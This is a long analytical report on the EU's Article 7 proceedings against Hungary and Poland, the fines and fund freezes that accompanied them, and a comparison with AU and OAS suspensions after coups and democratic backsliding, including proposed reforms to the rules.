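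Ministers held their first hearing on Hungary in September 2019, a year after Parliament's vote, and a second that December. The pandemic then stopped the hearings until June 2021. Six more followed, in May and November 2022, May 2023, June 2024, and May and October 2025, for a total of nine. At each hearing, the Hungarian government gives its view of the situation and the other ministers ask questions. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Questions and recommendations for Hungary in the Article 7 procedure*, the ministers never adopted any recommendations.

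The immediate reason was a lack of votes against Hungary. Zsiros reported in *No majority among EU countries to sanction Hungary over rule of law* that, before the May 2025 hearing, an EU diplomat doubted there were enough votes for a warning, let alone sanctions. Poland was no longer protecting Hungary, but Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had said in January 2024 that he would never let the EU punish a country for defending its sovereignty.

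Support for a warning may have been close to the 21 member states needed. In the same month, 20 signed a declaration condemning Hungary's new law against Pride marches, European Movement Ireland reports. But some of the 20 might not have voted for a warning, because a government risks much less by signing a declaration than by voting for a step that could lead to another member state losing its rights.

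Ministers probably also feared losing a vote, because Orbán could have presented that as an acquittal, whereas an open case at least kept Hungary under scrutiny. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency draws up the agenda. Hungary had the presidency in the second half of 2024 and held no hearing on itself, and eleven months passed between the seventh and eighth hearings.

In November 2025 Parliament voted 415 to 193, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a second follow-up report. It argued that any further delay would put the Council itself in breach of the rule of law. According to the European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*, members asked for the second stage to begin. The treaty lets Parliament start the first stage but not the second, and neither the Commission nor any group of nine governments took up the request.

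### Two ways of counting the delay

| | Poland | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| First contested step | 2 Dec 2015, Tribunal appointments | 21 Dec 2010, media law |
| Article 7 opened | 20 Dec 2017 | 12 Sep 2018 |
| From first contested step to opening | 2 years | 7 years 9 months |
| From opening to first hearing | 6 months | 12 months |
| From opening to new government taking office | 6 years | 7 years 8 months |
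| From first contested step to new government taking office | 8 years | 15 years 5 months |
| From opening to closure | 6 years 5 months | Open after more than 8 years |

The Article 7 cases against Poland and Hungary look much alike when measured from the opening of proceedings. But the EU took almost four times as long to open proceedings against Hungary as against Poland, counting from the first contested step in each country.

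The Commission treated Hungary and Poland differently partly because Hungary came first. In 2010 the Commission had no procedure short of Article 7, and it preferred to sue Hungary over individual laws. But it could have triggered Article 7 against Hungary at any time and never did. Until March 2021, Hungary's Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that was the largest in Parliament and supplied every Commission president in those years. Poland's PiS sat with a smaller group and had no comparable allies.

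In both cases, the governments reached no decision in their part of the procedure. No measure took effect, so the wait has no end date, whichever starting point is used.

### Hungary since the 2026 election

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament on 12 April 2026, on the highest turnout since Hungary's first free elections in 1990, and Orbán conceded. Magyar took office on 9 May. His government has since joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had always refused to join (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). In July parliament amended the constitution to restore the Constitutional Court's full jurisdiction.

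The same amendment removed the president of the republic immediately and restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended the mandates of four of them. Orbán's government had also used an age limit to remove judges. Magyar's supporters can answer that he was restoring an older rule to undo a capture of the court. But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee had warned a month earlier, in its *Flash report on the Article 7 procedure* (2026), that democracy can't depend on the self-restraint of any party with two thirds of the seats.

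After meeting Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, in June, Magyar said that the proceedings could be over by October, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026). Ministers discussed Hungary on 26 May and 16 June without closing the case.

Ending the Hungarian case is harder than ending the Polish one was. The Commission had opened the Polish case and could withdraw its own proposal. Parliament opened the Hungarian case and needs a two-thirds majority to withdraw it. *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026) puts that majority at 480 of 719 members, which assumes everyone votes. The EPP, which Tisza has joined, has 184 members. The conservative and far-right groups, which opposed the proceedings from the start, together have almost 200. Even if all of these members voted to close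 the case, they would need nearly a hundred more votes from the Socialists and the liberals.

Parliament planned a fact-finding mission to Hungary for late October. Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green who leads Parliament's work on the case, expected her report in early 2027 and told Genovese that she would work through a checklist. One item is the repeal of a 2021 law, presented as child protection, that restricts what minors can see or read about homosexuality and gender transition. When Genovese wrote, Magyar's government had neither repealed the law nor announced that it would.

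Other items are less prominent but probably harder to settle. The Helsinki Committee's report of June 2026 lists 13 areas of concern, from secret surveillance to the segregation of Roma children in schools. The new government had stopped using state advertising to reward friendly media, for example, but had not changed the rules that let its predecessor do so. By November, seven Hungarian civil society groups saw important progress but described it as "far from comprehensive" in HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values* (2026).

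The EPP called for the proceedings to be closed on 6 November. Tomas Tobé, one of its vice-presidents, conceded that a few months could not repair years of damage, but wanted the EU to monitor the reforms without keeping Article 7 open, according to infoGyőr's *Az Európai Néppárt a Magyarországgal szembeni, 7. cikk szerinti eljárás lezárását szorgalmazza* (2026). *Az Európai Parlamentben szólalkoztak össze a tiszás és a fideszes képviselők* (Karóczkai and Dózsa, 2026) describes a sharp exchange between Tisza and Fidesz members during Parliament's debate on 24 November about restoring the rule of law in Hungary. That day the EPP Group argued in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the country was no longer breaching the EU's core values.

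The Socialists, whose votes could decide Hungary's bid to end the scrutiny, want more reforms first. By 7 December the question had become tied to bargaining over who will hold Parliament's senior posts in the second half of its term, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026).

### Court orders and daily fines

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg can act without a vote by governments. If the Commission believes a state is breaking EU law, it can sue the state and ask the Court for an interim order to stop the damage while the case continues.

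At the beginning of July 2018, a Polish law lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which threatened 27 of the court's 72 judges. The Commission applied to the EU's Court of Justice on 2 October. On 19 October, the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the law and let the judges return to work. The order came 17 days after the application and about 15 weeks after the forced retirements. Poland obeyed, its parliament changed the law in November, and the judges kept their posts.

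Hungary's earlier law on judges' retirement shows how much the interim order mattered. The law took effect in January 2012, and the Court ruled it illegal in November, which is quick for a full judgment. But the Commission had not asked for an interim order, and by the time of the ruling other people held the senior positions. Many of the retired judges took compensation instead of going back, and most of the new appointments stayed in place.

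A government can also ignore the Court. PiS had set up a Disciplinary Chamber that could punish judges, including for their rulings. On 14 July 2021, the Court ordered Poland to suspend it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, by then full of PiS appointees, declared the same day that such orders did not bind the country. On 27 October, 15 weeks after the order, the Court fined Poland €1 million a day.

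Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the fines from the country's EU funds. The Court halved the daily rate in April 2023, and the fines stopped that June, after passing €500 million. Poland had abolished the chamber in July 2022, although critics found many of the same faults in its replacement. The fines were not the only pressure on Poland, because the Commission had also made abolishing the chamber a condition for Poland's share of the EU's pandemic recovery money.

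In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, because the government had ignored a 2020 ruling on asylum seekers. Two years later the Helsinki Committee reported that the cost was still growing.

Until April 2026, the Court dealt with backsliding indirectly, through rules on judges, services or data protection. On 21 April, nine days after Orbán's defeat, the full Court ruled on the child protection law. Wahl notes that this was the first time it had found a state in breach of Article 2, which lists the values that Article 7 protects. The Court limited this new ground for finding a breach to cases that are "manifest and particularly serious".

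The ruling gives the Commission a way to defend those values without getting 21 governments to agree. But it came almost five years after Hungary passed the law in June 2021. An interim order could have shortened the wait only if the Commission had asked for one and the Court had agreed.

### Withholding money

The conditionality regulation, in force since January 2021, lets the EU suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. The decision needs an ordinary qualified majority, which is 15 of the 27 members representing 65% of the population. Ministers must decide within one month of the Commission's proposal, though they can extend this by two months in exceptional circumstances.

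No such limit applies to the Commission, and member states delayed it further before it opened a case. Poland and Hungary threatened in 2020 to veto the EU's seven-year budget over the regulation. To win them over, the other leaders agreed that the Commission would wait until the Court ruled on whether the regulation was legal. The Court upheld it in February 2022.

The Commission opened its case against Hungary on 27 April 2022, three weeks after Fidesz won its fourth election in a row. It proposed sanctions on 18 September, and ministers adopted them on 15 December, four days before the extended deadline. They suspended the money seven and a half months after the case opened, almost two years after the regulation took effect, and almost exactly twelve years after the media law.

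The suspension covered €6.3 billion of cohesion funds, which support the EU's poorer regions. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles* lists public procurement and the work of prosecutors among the grounds. These are problems of corruption, so the regulation would do little to deter a government that rigged its media laws but kept honest accounts.

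The EU withheld much more money under other rules. The Commission made €5.8 billion in recovery grants to Hungary depend on 27 reforms, which it called "super milestones", and blocked most of the country's cohesion funds over concerns about fundamental rights. By May 2023, the total withheld was €28.6 billion, according to Eunews (2023).

On 13 December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion of this after Hungary had strengthened the council that represents its judges. The timing looked bad because the next day Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) listed the large sums that remained blocked.

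A few weeks earlier, when the Commission approved €920 million in advance payments, a spokesperson had already denied that it was making concessions and insisted that it was simply applying the rules (Euronews, 2023). Parliament took the Commission to court over the larger release (Eunews, 2025). The dispute exposes a weakness of financial sanctions in a union where each member has a veto over foreign policy. A government that loses money can try to recover it by offering its votes on other issues.

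In November 2025 the EU was still withholding about €18 billion from Hungary. Hungary had already permanently lost €1 billion because suspended money eventually expires, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*.

The money started to come back within months of the change of government. On 29 May 2026 Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on terms for unlocking €16.4 billion, with a deadline of 31 August for the reforms. A senior official stressed that they had agreed on conditions, not payment, DW reported. Hungary notified the Commission on 9 September of what it had done, and the Commission proposed lifting the 2022 sanctions two weeks later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026). Ministers agreed to lift them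 on 13 October, 34 days after Hungary's notification.

Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reported that the decision restored €4.2 billion. Most of the difference from the original €6.3 billion had probably expired. The larger sum, up to €10 billion from the recovery fund, was nearly ready in late November. The Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of 127 targets, missing only one on tax rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). The paper's earlier *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026) explained that another €2.2 billion depended on academic freedom.

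The Commission withheld Poland's recovery money and most of its cohesion payments over the independence of its judges, though it never used the conditionality regulation against Poland. On 29 February 2024, 11 weeks after Tusk took office, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, two law professors whom Wahl cites, think this was too fast. They want the EU to pay Hungary only when the new laws are working in practice. But a new government that can't show its voters any benefit from reform may not last long enough to finish it.

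### Did the frozen money help to change the governments?

The financial pressure may have worked, since both governments lost power after the EU withheld large sums from them. In Hungary, the withheld €18 billion equalled roughly 8 or 9% of a year's national output, although the country would have received it over several years. Magyar promised to bring the money home, which even voters with no interest in judicial councils could understand. Tusk had made much the same promise in Poland in 2023.

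But domestic events fit the timing of Tisza's rise better than the EU's suspension of funds does. The EU suspended funds to Hungary in December 2022, and for more than a year afterwards no opposition party came close to Fidesz. Then in February 2024 journalists revealed that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, and Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider and the former husband of a justice minister, broke publicly with the party. His new party, Tisza, won nearly 30% of the vote in the European election that June. By November it was ahead of Fidesz in polls cited by CEPS (2026).

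Poland's voters also had strong domestic reasons to reject PiS. Inflation had passed 18% early in the election year, and a near-total ban on abortion had led many young people to oppose the party. PiS still won more votes than any other party, which suggests that the frozen funds had not turned the country against it.

The two kinds of explanation are hard to separate completely. McCourt (2026) names the ailing economy and corruption in public procurement among the problems that Magyar inherited. The corruption was the EU's main legal reason for withholding money, and the missing money had made the economy worse. But governments across Europe lost elections after the inflation of 2022 and 2023, including several that had received all the EU money they were due.

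No study seems to have measured how many votes the frozen money changed in either country, and comparing only two elections cannot settle the question. The money most likely helped the opposition slightly, more in Hungary than in Poland, by giving parties that were already gaining support something concrete to promise. Article 7 itself gave opposition parties no comparable promise to make.

There is firmer evidence that financial pressure led to changes in laws, as it did with Hungary's judicial council in 2023. But the Helsinki Committee found that the government carried out such changes incompletely and often only on paper.

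### The case for going slowly

Fidesz never accepted that the EU was applying the law. The European Conservative's *EU Parliament Reignites Article 7 Offensive in Political War on Hungary* describes the government's position that its policies reflected the will of Hungarian voters. After Parliament's vote in November 2025, Fidesz member Kinga Gál complained of 15 years of "the same political witch-hunt", according to the magazine's *EU Parliament Condemns Hungary for Protecting Its National Sovereignty*.

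The complaint is self-serving, but it describes a real danger, one the EU has some experience of. In February 2000 the far-right Freedom Party joined Austria's government after a free election. The other 14 members cut back their official contacts with Austria on the day the government took office, before it had passed any laws. Seven months later, three independent experts reported that the government was respecting European values and that the measures would become counterproductive if continued. The 14 then dropped them. The experts also recommended adding a warning stage to Article 7, with a hearing for the accused, and the member states did so in the Treaty of Nice.

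Party loyalty is another reason for caution. Genovese reports that the EPP protected Fidesz for years while Fidesz was a member, and now wants to close the case partly to give Tisza, its new Hungarian member, a political victory. Politicians who protect their allies this openly can presumably also punish their opponents. Suspending a state's vote is also serious because its citizens would still have to obey EU laws that their government could not vote on.

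Hungary's election result is the best evidence for those who defend the EU's slow approach. Voters removed Orbán themselves, and he couldn't blame his defeat on a suspension imposed from abroad. But this took 16 years, and the opposition had to win under rules that favoured Fidesz. The Helsinki Committee argues that the opposition's victory doesn't prove the system was fair, because state media worked for the government and public money was spent on its campaigns.

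The size of the required majority, not the delay, also protects governments from partisan punishment. A government with six allies would have been just as safe in a 2019 vote as it was in 2025. A vote in 2019 would have given Hungary a public answer and made each of the other governments defend its vote.

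## What explains the differences in speed, and which rule changes would reduce delay?

Organizations respond at different speeds mostly because they face different kinds of events. The AU has mainly dealt with coups, while the EU has dealt only with elected governments that weakened democracy step by step. Like the EU, the AU and the OAS have never suspended a member for weakening democracy in this way. The rest of the difference depends on which body decides, how many governments can block a decision, and how much leaders want to protect one another. A deadline that forces a vote would probably save the most time at the lowest risk. Automatic suspension would also be fast, but it is reasonably safe only for coups.

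### Comparing like with like

| Event | AU | OAS | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Median of 2 days to suspend, over 21 cases | 6 days to suspend Honduras | No case since Article 7 came into force |
| Elected leader dismantling checks or extending a term | No suspension | No suspension | No suspension and no formal warning |

The OAS took four days longer than the AU to respond to coups. Without the OAS's 72-hour ultimatum, the gap would have been about one day. The OAS figure comes from a single case, Honduras, so the evidence is thin. But the OAS had planned a similar timetable in 2002, when it called its General Assembly for the sixth day after officers removed Hugo Chávez.

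The AU, the OAS and the EU have never suspended a member for backsliding, so they differ only in their weaker measures. The AU took no action against Guinea when Alpha Condé rewrote the constitution to run again, and the OAS never voted on suspending Venezuela or Nicaragua. The OAS formally found an "alteration" in Venezuela ten months after its Secretary General first reported on the country, while EU ministers have made no finding on Hungary in more than eight years. But the EU withheld billions of euros from Hungary, and the AU and the OAS have no comparable sums to withhold.

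Any estimate of how fast the EU would respond to a coup is a guess. Article 7 sets no minimum time, and in 2000 the other 14 members reduced contacts with Austria on the day its new government took office. If soldiers arrested a prime minister and the leaders of all the other members were appalled, the EU could plausibly suspend the country's voting rights within a week or two.

### Four organizations doing the same job

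Heidi Hardt's *Time to React* (2014) comes closer to a fair comparison because it measures how quickly several organizations launch peace operations. Its results apply to suspensions only by analogy.

Hardt collected data on 61 operations between 1991 and 2009 by the AU, the EU, the OAS and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), measuring the time from when the host government or the United Nations called for an operation to when it began on the ground. The AU took 3.8 months on average and the EU took six, with the other two in between, according to the Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), a review by Michael Snyder. The EU therefore took almost 60% longer than the AU, but that gap is far smaller than the one between two days and eight years.

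Money can't explain that ranking, since the richest organization came last. After interviewing 50 ambassadors at the four headquarters, Hardt concluded that unspoken rules and personal networks determine how quickly an organization responds. AU ambassadors settle their differences in hallways and over dinner, and one described the group as a family. EU ambassadors go through a long series of formal meetings. In one of Hardt's cases, Serbia threatened to end the OSCE's mission in Kosovo after Kosovo declared independence in 2008. The Serbian ambassador had become friends with colleagues at a regular lunch for women ambassadors, and she pressed her government to let the mission continue.

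Snyder finds the conclusions more persuasive than the methods. Hardt did not control for the type of operation, and governments will think longer about sending an armed battalion than a few civilian advisers. Snyder also objects that the book examines how ambassadors decide but leaves out the search for troops and equipment, which can take just as long. If the EU's operations were on average harder to equip, some of its extra two months came from that difficulty rather than from how its ambassadors socialize.

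Hardt recommends that organizations give ambassadors more room for informal contact. This would be cheap and would probably help most where members agree on the goal but not the method, as they did over Niger in 2023. But informal deals leave no record for anyone to check. Friendship can also slow a suspension, because an ambassador who defies instructions in order to save a peace mission might also defy them to protect a friend's government from suspension.

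### Clear triggers and automatic suspension

A coup has an undisputed date, and the weeks after it are the best time to act. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) point out that an organization can still hope to stop the change from becoming permanent during that time. If a government has been rigging elections for years, suspension would have to turn an established authoritarian regime into a democracy, which is much harder.

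The Commonwealth's treatment of Nigeria shows how much a triggering event can affect the speed of a response. General Sani Abacha seized power in November 1993, and the Commonwealth took no action on Nigeria's membership for two years. In November 1995, while Commonwealth leaders were gathering for a summit in New Zealand, Abacha's government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists. The leaders suspended Nigeria the next day.

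But a clearly dated event isn't enough to bring a quick response. The African Union suspended neither Tunisia after its self-coup nor Zimbabwe after the army moved against Robert Mugabe. Such an event seems to speed up members that are already willing to act, as the Venezuelan supreme court's ruling did in 2017.

The matching reform is automatic suspension. A state would lose its seat as soon as its government was removed by force, and members would vote only on whether to give the seat back. This would usually save the AU very little time. If every suspension in its 21 cases had taken effect by the second day, it would have saved 112 days in total, 89 of them in Togo in 2005, Sudan in 2019 and Niger in 2023. The larger gain would be in cases like Zimbabwe and Chad, where the AU never suspended the government.

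The main objection to automatic suspension is that it could punish countries wrongly. Somebody still has to certify that a coup has happened, and in Honduras the supreme court and most of Congress insisted that it had not. In Burkina Faso in 2014, the army handed over power within the AU's two-week ultimatum, but an automatic rule would have punished the country anyway. Such a rule would also prevent members from weighing the harm to the population that Steininger warns of. Members could reduce these risks by requiring a vote to confirm the suspension within, say, 14 days. They would have to decide whether a suspension without a vote lapses, which would let reluctant governments end it by doing nothing, or continues, which could prolong a mistaken one.

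Automatic suspension would be much more dangerous for backsliding, because the events are ambiguous and most governments are innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization watches 105 elected governments and five of them are dismantling democracy. If its indicators flag four of those five and wrongly flag ten of the other 100, it would suspend more innocent governments than guilty ones. Even if they wrongly flagged only two of the 100, it would suspend two innocent governments along with the four guilty ones, and both would have good reason to leave the organization.

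### Standing bodies and deadlines

The African Union (AU) leaves its decision to the 15-member Peace and Security Council (PSC), which meets in continuous session. Under the AU's protocol, the PSC acts on behalf of the other member states, which agree to carry out its decisions.

The OAS and the EU also keep ambassadors in one city, but those ambassadors can't suspend a member. Suspension requires a General Assembly session in the OAS and decisions by ministers and national leaders in the EU.

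Delegating the decision seems to matter more in a large organization. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Credible Commitments?* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2019), a study of suspensions worldwide between 1980 and 2010, finds that larger organizations suspend less because more members means more potential vetoes. The AU is the largest of the three but suspends the most. It is probably an exception because 40 of its 55 members have no vote on suspensions.

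Still, a smaller body would not have saved much time over Honduras, because the OAS Assembly gathered in only two days. Nor would it help when most members are unwilling to act. A voting deadline is a more promising reform. The EU's budget rule has one, and in 2022 ministers suspended Hungary's funds just before it ran out. They never voted under Article 7, which has no deadline. A six-month limit there would have forced a vote on Poland by June 2018 and on Hungary by March 2019.

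A deadline's effect depends heavily on its wording, because one that calls only for a meeting or a review lets members comply without deciding anything. The OAS's ten-day rule of 1991 required only a meeting, so the foreign ministers complied with it after Peru's self-coup while Alberto Fujimori stayed in power. The AU's six-month limit for restoring constitutional order has repeatedly passed without the sanctions that were supposed to follow.

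Forcing a vote also has risks. An accused government that wins can claim an acquittal, though members can reduce this problem by allowing a new vote whenever there is new evidence. If the date is fixed, the accused government can also plan to leave just before the vote. Greece's military regime walked out of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organization, in December 1969, on the day ministers were due to vote on suspending Greece.

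A tougher version reverses the default, so that a penalty takes effect unless a large majority rejects it by a deadline. The EU uses this method for fines under the euro's budget rules. In 2018 the European Commission proposed it for the rule later used to withhold funds from Hungary, but the member governments insisted on an ordinary vote. That choice may have made little difference. When Spain and Portugal broke the euro's budget rules in 2016, the Commission recommended fines of zero, so the reluctance to punish now came from the Commission rather than the ministers.

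### How many governments can block

The next table shows how many governments can prevent each decision if every eligible state takes part.

| Decision | States counted | Votes needed | Enough to block | Does abstaining help to block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSC suspension | 15 | 10 | 6 | No |
| PSC suspension of one of its own members | 14 | 10 | 5 | No |
| OAS suspension | 34, including the accused | 23 | 12 | Yes |
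| EU finding of a clear risk, Article 7(1) | 26 | 21 | 6 | Yes |
| EU finding of a serious and persistent breach, Article 7(2) | 26 | All votes cast | 1 | No |
| EU suspension of rights, Article 7(3) | 26 | 19, with 65% of the population | 8, or fewer with over 35% of the population | Yes |

Under the African Union's rules, a member of the Peace and Security Council (PSC) cannot vote on its own case, so five other governments are enough to block action against it. The number needed falls when members stay away, to four if only ten attend.

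Suspending a member of the OAS appears to take 23 votes, which is two thirds of 34 rounded up. Nicaragua's departure in 2023 left 34 members if Cuba counts and 33 if it doesn't. The OAS evidently counts Cuba, because in July 2024 the Permanent Council rejected a text on Venezuela that had 17 votes and needed 18, and 17 would have been a majority of 33. The accused state also stays in the total. Since Cuba never votes and the accused state is very unlikely to vote for its own suspension, ten other governments can block a suspension by not attending. The Caribbean Community has 14 members in the OAS, enough to do this alone.

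Under Article 354 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2020), abstentions cannot block the leaders' finding of a breach, so a single government can stop it only by openly voting no. The European Parliament can also block a finding of a breach, or of a risk of one, by refusing its consent. Consent requires a two-thirds majority that includes more than half of all members. If all 719 current members voted, 240 votes against would block it.

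The AU and the OAS both require a two-thirds vote, so the threshold can't explain why the AU suspends members so much more often. Six governments can block either a PSC suspension or an EU warning, although six is 40% of the PSC and only 23% of the states voting on a warning. The EU's second stage is the exception, because one ally can block action.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019) find that demanding voting rules and larger organizational size both reduce suspensions. But a determined majority can sometimes ignore the voting rule. *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley 2018) lists the Arab League as requiring unanimity, apart from the state concerned, yet in November 2011 the League suspended Syria from its meetings although Lebanon and Yemen voted against. EU governments could not disregard their voting rule in this way, because the Court of Justice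 can review whether they followed the procedure in Article 7.

In November 2023 the European Parliament proposed ending the unanimity requirement in Article 7, setting a clear timeframe and having the Court decide whether a state had breached the EU's values. Writing for the Prague think tank EUROPEUM, Jankovsky discusses the proposal in the context of enlargement, since each new member would bring another potential veto. If the four-fifths rule applied to both findings, an accused government would need six allies instead of one to block a finding of breach. With the majority that already applies to the final stage, it would normally need eight.

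Parliament's plan would be hard to adopt because changing the treaty requires every member's agreement, including that of any member that expects to need an ally's veto. There is also a good argument for a high voting threshold, since a bare majority might punish a rival party's government for ordinary policies. Four fifths seems a reasonable compromise because it would prevent a single ally from blocking a decision while still requiring broad agreement.

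In 2016 the law professor Kim Lane Scheppele suggested a way around the veto that would not require changing the treaty. The EU would proceed against Poland and Hungary together, so that neither could block action against the other. But Article 354 excludes only "the Member State in question" from the vote, and a court might read that as one state at a time.

Other organizations have used their rules on credentials, which decide who may occupy a state's seat. The OAS seated the Venezuelan opposition's envoy in 2019 with 18 votes, five or six fewer than a suspension would have required. In April 2014 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegates' voting rights less than a month after Russia annexed Crimea. Steininger calls this use of credentials a form of "irregular suspension". It is quick, but it bypasses the larger majority required for suspension, which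 was meant to protect governments from unfair treatment.

### Why leaders protect one another

Most presidents have some reason to fear their own army, so a rule against coups protects nearly everyone who votes on it, while a rule against extending presidential terms would threaten several of them. This difference in self-interest probably explains the AU's record better than any of its procedures do.

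*Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (Debre 2025) describes how organizations with many authoritarian members help those members survive. In 2008 the Southern African Development Community (SADC) blocked the publication of independent reports on Zimbabwe's election and helped broker a deal that kept Robert Mugabe in office. It did not intervene when the army removed him in 2017, once it was clear that the wider regime would remain. Debre concludes that such organizations protect regimes rather than individual leaders. The AU only partly fits this pattern. It has endorsed flawed elections in countries such as Uganda, but it has also suspended many juntas that left much of the old regime in place.

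The proportion of authoritarian members matters most in Debre's research. Membership in the Gulf Cooperation Council, one of the most authoritarian organizations, raises a regime's chances of survival more than sixfold. The Gulf monarchies' oil wealth may explain some of that increase. But SADC protected Mugabe even though its members included democracies such as South Africa and Botswana. The EU has very few authoritarian governments, yet support from party allies and one or two other leaders was enough to protect Viktor Orbán under a unanimity rule.

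Backsliding democracies can also help protect other governments from punishment. Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025) report that India has joined China and Russia in the UN General Assembly to block efforts to punish human rights violations in Iran.

Members also avoid suspending countries they need. The 2019 study finds that geopolitically important states, especially those with large oil reserves, are less likely to lose their membership rights. Venezuela fits this pattern well, because it sold oil on easy terms to the Caribbean states whose votes the OAS needed. Gabon also exports oil, but the PSC suspended it in a day, perhaps because its customers are mostly outside Africa and the governments on the PSC therefore had little to lose.

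Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2014 version of the study shows how rare suspensions were, though it did not test oil or voting rules. It identifies 2,395 cases between 1981 and 2007 in which a country backslid in a given year, mostly human rights declines and states of emergency. Each year had between 55 and 105 cases, and organizations suspended a state in about two of them. More severe backsliding made a suspension or a threat of one only slightly more likely. Moving from a two-point improvement to a two-point decline on a 21-point scale of democracy raised the chance by 0.4 percentage points.

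The paper's largest effect was for countries that an organization had already suspended and readmitted, which were 29 percentage points more likely to face suspension again. The paper's explanation is that members repeat a punishment that seemed to work, but only two countries in the sample fit this description, so the estimate could easily reflect something peculiar to them. The effects of a state's wealth, its population and its closeness to the United States were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

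### Letting others establish the facts or raise the alarm

No procedural change can make leaders want to punish one another, but independent fact-finding can make it more embarrassing for them to do nothing. The AU's protocol already provides for a suitable group, the Panel of the Wise, made up of five respected Africans who serve for three years. It also provides for an early warning system, whose information the chairperson of the AU Commission must use to advise the PSC. If the panel reported publicly within 30 days on any disputed election or constitutional change, members that want to act would have a fixed event to respond to, as they do after a coup. Three experts did this kind of fact-finding well in Austria's case in 2000, although the other governments asked for their opinion only after imposing the sanctions.

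Investigators need access, however, and they can't force a decision, as the OAS commission on Nicaragua found in 2019. Governments can also use an inquiry as a respectable way to postpone a vote, so it would work best with deadlines for both the report and the vote that follows. Governments will also try to choose friendly experts, so an organization would do better to appoint investigators before a crisis.

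The other proposal is to let a country's courts or legislature ask for help directly. Under Article 17 of the OAS Democratic Charter, only the government can do so. If Venezuela's National Assembly had had this right in January 2016, it could have appealed to the OAS nearly five months before the Secretary General did. The EU has a partial equivalent, because national judges can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. Polish judges used this route to challenge changes to their courts, and the government threatened them with disciplinary proceedings in response.

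Giving courts and legislatures a right to call on the organization carries a risk, because they can themselves threaten democracy. In Honduras in 2009, the supreme court and Congress would probably have used such a right against President Manuel Zelaya, and the soldiers who removed him could then have claimed to be responding to a constitutional alarm. A captured court could also send the organization a stream of complaints about the opposition. The safest version would let either institution, or a large minority of legislators, obtain a debate and an independent inquiry within a fixed time, but not a suspension. A false alarm would then take up only a few weeks of the organization's time. Legislative minorities need this right because an elected leader who dismantles democracy usually controls the majority in parliament, and often the highest court as well.

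## Does suspension change what happens after a coup?

Pressure from abroad probably shortens some coup leaders' time in power, but there is little evidence on what suspension achieves by itself. The claim that suspension deters coups looked strong until about 2019 but is much weaker now. No study seems to show that suspending a state sooner leads to better results.

Suspension could discourage soldiers elsewhere from trying a coup, shorten the junta's rule, bring elections forward, or damage the state's reputation and finances. These effects need separate tests because they can conflict. Gabon's coup leader held an election within twenty months and won it, which ended the suspension but extended his rule.

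### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers seize power in 20 countries. Ten of the juntas are weak and will leave within two years, ten are strong and will stay, and suspension changes neither outcome. An organization that prefers cases where it expects to succeed might suspend eight countries with weak juntas and two with strong ones. Eight of the ten suspended juntas then leave, compared with two of the other ten, and suspension looks very effective. If the organization instead saves suspension for the hardest cases, the figures are reversed, and suspension seems to keep juntas in power.

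Organizations suspend some states more readily than others, which probably distorts estimates of suspension's effect in both directions. Researchers call this a selection problem. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, summarizing their book for Good Authority, report that organizations are less likely to suspend states with more oil, larger economies or alliances with regional powers. The states they suspend are therefore weaker and perhaps readier to give in, which would make suspension look more effective than it is. But Hosoi (2025), in *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État*, found that the African Union rarely imposed sanctions for coups since 2007 that were not purely military. If openly military juntas are more determined to stay, suspension would look less effective than it is.

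The AU suspends nearly every country where soldiers take power, so it has little room to choose easy cases. This also means researchers have almost no unsuspended countries to use for comparison. Zimbabwe and Chad were not suspended, but they are too few and too unusual to serve as a control group.

A single case can't show whether suspension changes what happens after a coup. After Egypt's coup in 2013, the AU suspended the country, while President Obama avoided the word "coup" and American aid continued. Democracy did not return. According to *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, a firm American condemnation might have pushed Egypt back towards democracy, pushed it further away, or made no difference.

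### Do juntas fall sooner?

*Even Generals Need Friends*, by Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), is the main study of how long coup leaders stay in power. They compared new data on each leader's time in power with domestic and international reactions to the coup, which they took from events data (dated records of what governments and other actors said and did). They had expected hostile reactions to shorten a leader's rule, and they found that international responses, especially from strong actors, had a "profound influence" on its length. They also found tentative signs that other states' reactions mattered most during the Cold War and those of international organizations mattered most afterwards.

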